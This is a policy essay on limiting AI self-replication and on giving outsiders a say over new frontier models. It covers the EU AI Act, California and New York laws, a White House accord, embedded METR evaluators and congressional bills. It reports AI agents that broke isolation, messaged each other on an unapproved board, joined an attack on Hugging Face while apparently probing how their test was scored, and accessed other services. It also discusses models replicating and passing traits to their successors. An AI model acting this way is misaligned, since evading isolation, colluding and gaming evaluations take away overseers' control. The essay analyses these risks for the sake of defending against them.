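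On balance, the objection gives good reason to doubt that a leading model could escape and spread on its own today, but it does little to discount the trend, since the experiments have removed one artificial advantage after another and the models still succeed. Small open models face the fewest obstacles, but they are the least capable of doing harm.

### What the Hugging Face incident adds

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can leave the systems assigned to them and act together against a real company, outside a replication experiment. It was not a case of self-replication. According to METR, the agents mainly seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored. METR counted about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved, and about 700 joined the attack.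 According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other public services.

Detection was slow. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to establish that its agents were probably involved, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. If one escaped copy and all its descendants had each made a new copy every day, there would have been 512 copies after nine days.

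The incident also exposes a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill exempts anything that happens during structured testing, so an identical event would apparently not trigger the government's emergency powers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Researchers need some exemption to run experiments like Palisade's, but it should not cover what happens outside the test environment.

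### Protecting weights and computing accounts

A ban is easiest to enforce by guarding the weights. A company can store them on a few machines and limit how fast data leaves those machines. If a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying it out would take about 23 days, long enough for even a slow investigation. Ordinary answers to customers are short text, so the limit barely affects them.

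This works well for agents that only answer questions or write software. It works much less well for agents that do AI research, because their job requires them to load, alter and move checkpoints hundreds of times a day. For these agents, a company would have to check the destination of every transfer against an approved list, using software that the agents can't change.

Cloud companies could add a second barrier by checking who is renting their chips. Identity checks stopped many of the models in RepliBench, though an agent could use stolen credentials or find a person willing to sign up for it. An agent that broke into a computer, as in Palisade's experiment, would not need to rent chips at all. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, that Senate bill would require a plan that includes proposals for continuously monitoring hardware and cloud inputs. Such monitoring would help more against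 large models than small ones, for the same reason that chip tracking works better against large training runs.

### Finding every copy

Once copies spread, enforcement becomes a race. Suppose each copy tries to take over $k$ machines and succeeds with probability $p$, and defenders disable a share $d$ of the copies before they can spread further. Each copy then leads on average to

$$R=k\,p\,(1-d)$$

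new ones, and the spread dies out if $R$ stays below 1. With ten attempts per copy and a 30% success rate, defenders have to stop more than two thirds of the copies in time. With twenty attempts, they have to stop more than five sixths. Fixing the weakness that the copies exploit lowers $p$ for all of them at once, so it may achieve more than hunting for them individually.

Stopping the growth would still leave the existing copies running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* stresses that people can't contain such an agent at a single point and must disable every copy. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each of 512 copies, they have only a 0.6% chance of finding them all, and on average they miss five.

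Prevention is therefore much more valuable than detection here. Accordingly, the Beijing statement asks developers to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines, through thorough tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that developers should show this to the authorities in their own country.

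Tests alone aren't enough for a company that runs thousands of agents. If an agent made no unauthorised copy in 3,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be about one in a thousand. At that rate, 30,000 agents, roughly the number Anthropic had working on one platform in August, would make about 30 unauthorised copies if each had one comparable opportunity. A company would also need barriers that work even when an agent misbehaves.

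### Weights that anyone may copy

None of this works for openly published models. Anyone may download them, run them on their own machines and pass them on. A ban on self-replication would still allow this, because people are doing the copying. But from outside, a person's download looks the same as one by an agent using that person's account.

A shutdown order doesn't help either, because the developer can't shut down a copy on somebody else's computer. The AI Kill Switch Act requires officials to consider how a developer makes its weights available when defining which systems the law covers, but it can't restore the developer's control over copies that others already have. The bill also exempts anyone who runs a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

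A rule can control copying only until a model is published. Legisletter notes that S. 2938 treats the open release of a covered model as deployment, so its compliance rules would apply to the release. For models already published, a government could punish people who deliberately let them replicate, and computer owners could defend themselves as they do against other malicious software. In most of these cases, a government could not enforce the ban against the copying itself, though the ban might still deter the people responsible.

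A ban could still be useful even if it didn't prevent every violation. If any unauthorised copy counts as a serious incident, staff know they must report it without first debating whether it did harm. Lists of approved machines also make violations fairly easy to recognise inside a company. The ban would need a narrow definition of copying, because staff would soon ignore alerts if every server restart triggered one.

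### What a perfect ban would leave alone

Even if all these problems were solved and no AI system ever copied itself without approval, model A could still propose the design of model B inside an AI company, write its training code, generate its data and grade the candidates. People would approve the training run and supply the chips. B would start from random weights, so training it would create no unauthorized copy of A. But A's preferences could still shape B, as the experiments on teachers and graders showed.

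Hintze finds that it is not yet technically or economically feasible for large language models to reproduce by teaching their offspring. That is reassuring about a model acting alone, but a company that asks its model to help build the next one provides the money, hardware and engineers that the model lacks. Traits can then spread without any model copying itself, as the habit of pleasing graders did in the earlier example.

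Boudry and Friederich worried most about AI systems "going feral", and a ban on self-replication targets that danger. Inside a company, the danger is that people keep control of reproduction but let software choose which candidates to reproduce. The Beijing statement is broader than a ban on copying because it also covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, but it calls only for human approval and assistance. A company could meet both conditions by having an executive approve the training run and an engineer start it, even if neither knew why the software had chosen that candidate over a thousand others.

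## Who outside the company can refuse a new model?

The executive who approves a training run and the engineer who starts it usually work for the same company. Their approval is a form of human authority, but it gives no say to others the model may affect. An outsider could have a right to be told about a model, inspect it, delay it or refuse it.

As of December 2026, outsiders mostly have the right to be told about a new model. The European Commission can also inspect a model and press the company to withdraw it from the EU market. None of the American laws described below lets an outsider refuse a model. Existing powers also mostly concern a model's release, but a model can start shaping its successors as soon as the company uses it for research.

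### What the existing laws cover

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The company must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the model's development. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, with or without independent experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

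This comes close to a veto over release, but it gives the Commission little control over development. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before it reaches the market. A recital also exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model, if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company that keeps model A in-house for research and sells only its successor, B, could argue that A never came under the Act. The Commission could reply that A's work on B is one of the risks of developing B, and demand an account of it, but by then A would have finished that work.

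SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has applied since January 2026 and covers internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. They must also send a state office summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can't delay or block a model. It can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company breaks its framework, so the framework is binding until the company changes it.

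A company can also choose which of its promises are subject to that penalty. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and use another "for real".

Legislators have twice tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to begin training a model until they could shut it down fully. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or to use it for anything beyond training and testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which had a similar ban on release, in June 2025. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and made the rest similar to the law California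 later enacted, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

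- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord covers training more explicitly than the state laws do, but it gives no outsider the power to stop anything. The board committee comes closest, but its directors owe their duties to the company. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing, so six companies could each pass a different audit. The signatories promise to meet and agree on standards, and they accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

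| | Who must learn about a model | Who may inspect it | Which outsider may refuse it | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission and its experts | The Commission, for the EU market | Mainly release, with some duties on development |
| California and New York | The public and a state office | No general right | Nobody | Release and internal use |
| White House Accord | A committee of the company's board | An outside auditor | Nobody | Training and deployment |

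### Amodei's other four principles

In June 2026, Dario Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or restrict a model's deployment (杨, *Anthropic CEO：政府应有权阻止、限制高风险新AI模型的部署*). In his November essay, he wanted that power to cover training and internal use as well. Besides the waiting period, the essay contains four principles for legislation.

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly report serious incidents. This would require a check before training, which none of the American laws does. Anthropic has already begun making such assessments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Mowshowitz supports the requirement and Amodei's call for independent audits of the reports, but doesn't know how anyone could write the requirement so that it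 would be hard for a determined company to game.

Government agencies or licensed private testers would also test every frontier model. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) lists loss of control, cybersecurity and national security as the main subjects of these tests. Testers would also attack the company's defences to see whether a thief could take its models or algorithms. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its commercial release, its training or its internal use.

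The power over internal use matters most for lineage controls, because a model that never reaches a customer can still write training code for the next one. Blocking a particular training run would be harder to justify, since the agency would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

The third principle would make every frontier company admit embedded evaluators. The last principle would let the government control the pace of the whole industry, and Amodei offers two versions. One caps the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. The other forbids models that reach certain capabilities unless safeguards have improved to match. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for improving their safeguards, whereas a cap slows careful and careless companies equally. That is a good reason, but an agency can count chips more easily than it can judge whether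 safeguards have kept up, and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute its judgment.

### Bills in Congress

Bills before Congress include the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow emergency shutdown orders, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the Sanders and Casar bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

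| Proposal | What the government could stop | When it could act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | The training, internal use or release of a particular model | Before each of these steps | An essay, with no bill yet |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system already running | After a serious incident | Introduced in July, not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A whole class of systems | Before anyone builds them | Introduced in September, not law |

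A shutdown order is a poor way to control lineage. By the time an incident occurs, the model may have generated data for its successor, graded the successor and chosen among its checkpoints. Switching the model off would leave the successor running, unless the order also covered descendants and the company had records good enough to find them.

Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless these pass before early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January and their leaders want to act. The White House may oppose them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so a law that Trump dislikes would need many Republican votes.

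### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most intrusive outside checks at present are voluntary. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic's employees may talk to them much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. In the September plan described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, such evaluators check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.

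The evaluators may not see customer data, legally privileged information or, by default, the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share architectural details when they really matter. The team has signed binding agreements, and even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. The limit on architecture could matter for lineage because a design change might make a successor's reasoning harder to read, and the evaluators might learn of it only if the company decided it was important enough to mention.

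METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto publication. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes its promise that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR's separate study of Anthropic's research speed was heavily redacted, which shows how much the choice of categories may affect what the public can read.

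METR is the only organisation at the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI made the same commitment as Anthropic in September. But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic later became more open in the talks. Both companies have since given evaluators access, though Mowshowitz still thinks it falls short of what they promised.

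In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He is probably right if they try to cover everything. But six people could look closely at each of the company's promotion decisions, about 35 a year at Anthropic's recent pace. For most of the experiments and incidents behind those decisions, they could check only a sample.

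The main weakness of the arrangement is that none of METR's published rights lets it hold a model back. METR can tell the public what it found, though perhaps after the model has gone into use. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that banking regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike METR, bank examiners report to an agency that can order a bank to stop what it is doing. Experts also told Reuters they worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A law could fix both problems by having an agency assign the evaluators and making their written objection delay a promotion until the agency decides.

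### When a veto binds only one developer

A veto can make AI development more dangerous if it applies to a careful company but not to its rivals. Suppose a careful developer and its rival each have half of all use, and 2% of the careful developer's models and 10% of the rival's are dangerous. Dangerous models then account for 6% of use. An agency starts to review only the careful developer's models and catches nine in ten of the dangerous ones. The resulting delays shrink the careful developer's customer base by a tenth, relative to its rival's, in each generation.

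After seven generations, the careful developer's market share has fallen from 50% to 32%. Only 0.2% of its models are dangerous, but dangerous models account for 6.8% of all use because many customers have moved to the rival. If the developer had lost half as many customers, the veto would have made almost no difference overall. If the same veto bound both companies and neither lost customers, dangerous models would account for 0.6% of all use.

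The numbers are invented, but they illustrate selection among companies, in which customers and investors favour whichever developer's new models no outsider can refuse. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the effect could be quick, because a 90-day review that applied to only one company would turn a two-month lead into a one-month deficit.

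Amodei's oldest answer is the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. If customers and staff prefer a company whose models outsiders have checked, giving outsiders a veto could even increase that company's market share. But Amodei concedes that this strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may mention a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, and other companies may then copy it.

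### Common standards, export controls and treaties

The surest way to stop rivals from gaining is to hold them to the same rules. Companies could agree on common standards, and Amodei wants them to start without waiting for a law. He admits that some of the most useful agreements would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back products. Voluntary agreements are also fragile. InfoCom reports his argument that the public would be at risk if even one company backed away from its promises.

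A federal law would solve this within the United States. The stricter state rules that Amodei wants to allow could recreate some of the competition problem, but a company would gain little from moving its headquarters if a state's rule applied to every developer that sold there.

No American law can bind a Chinese developer. Amodei's main answer is to increase the American lead, which he puts at rarely more than six to twelve months, so that American companies can slow down without losing it. According to InfoCom, he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres from China, protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, and take stricter measures against distillation. He supports three bills on exports, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips sold abroad. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*,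 lawmakers were negotiating at the end of November to include the bills in defence legislation that must pass before the end of the year. The export controls may therefore become law well before any of the safeguards that a longer lead is supposed to allow.

An international agreement would bind the rivals rather than rely on staying ahead of them. Such an agreement is the last step of the September plan, after coordination among democracies. The two governments have taken a small step by agreeing to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it gives neither country a right to inspect or refuse the other's models.

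Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted the case for slowing down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump's response to the September essay as "whoever wins AI wins". InfoCom reports that Trump cites the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. His administration prefers voluntary access to models and the voluntary Accord. Alberto also quotes China's state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

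The newspaper has a point about the barriers, since Amodei openly wants to hold back China's access to chips. Export controls give American companies more time, but they also make a treaty harder to reach, because they give China a reason to see any proposal for a joint slowdown as a way of preserving the American lead. A trade might resolve this, such as relaxing some American controls in return for inspections, but it would shorten the lead that the rest of Amodei's plan depends on.

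### Objections to a government veto

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, calls federal testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for licences. Quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts that models will queue for approval, causing China to win, and that large companies will capture the regulator.

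The queue is a problem, but enough staff would make it manageable. If six companies each finished a model every six weeks, an agency would receive one a week. Under the simple queue model used earlier, an agency that could handle 1.1 models a week would take ten weeks on average to reach a decision, so Sacks is right about an agency with barely enough staff. One that could handle two a week would take a week on average. Extending the agency's power to training and internal use could triple the number of cases to three a week. An agency that could handle only two would then have a backlog that kept growing, so Congress would have to pay for more testers when it extended the power.

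A more serious objection, which Brivael Le Pogam raised about the waiting period, is that officials could misuse their power. A government that could block internal use could hold up a company that had criticised it, or demand special access to a model in return for approval. A power to refuse training would be especially easy to abuse, because the evidence would be mostly forecasts that few outsiders could judge. Published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and a quick appeal to a court would help. However, much of the evidence would be secret, so judges would need technical advisers who could see it.

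Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that a veto is too weak. According to Common Dreams, they argue that judging models one by one will fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what a model could do, so dangerous development would continue "with a stamp of approval". The weakness of current tests supports their argument. But a general ban also depends on measurement, because it needs a definition of what it forbids and somebody has to decide whether a particular model meets it. A ban can make mistakes less dangerous by setting its limit well below the level at which models become dangerous. An agency could do the same by refusing models whenever the evidence was unclear, if politicians let it.

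Sacks and Le Pogam expect large companies to shape the rules so that smaller ones can't compete. There is better evidence that large companies will try to weaken the rules. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says that Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophic harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), apparently about the same draft, gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would have made these numbers a condition for blocking a model, while California's law uses almost the same numbers to define the catastrophic risks that companies must assess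 and report on.

A model that gradually passed a bad habit to its successors would never meet that condition, because no single step would threaten imminent harm. In an essay six weeks later, Amodei proposes letting the government act much earlier. He promises to make legislation on his principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws in practice, and proposes testing this by having somebody write the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.
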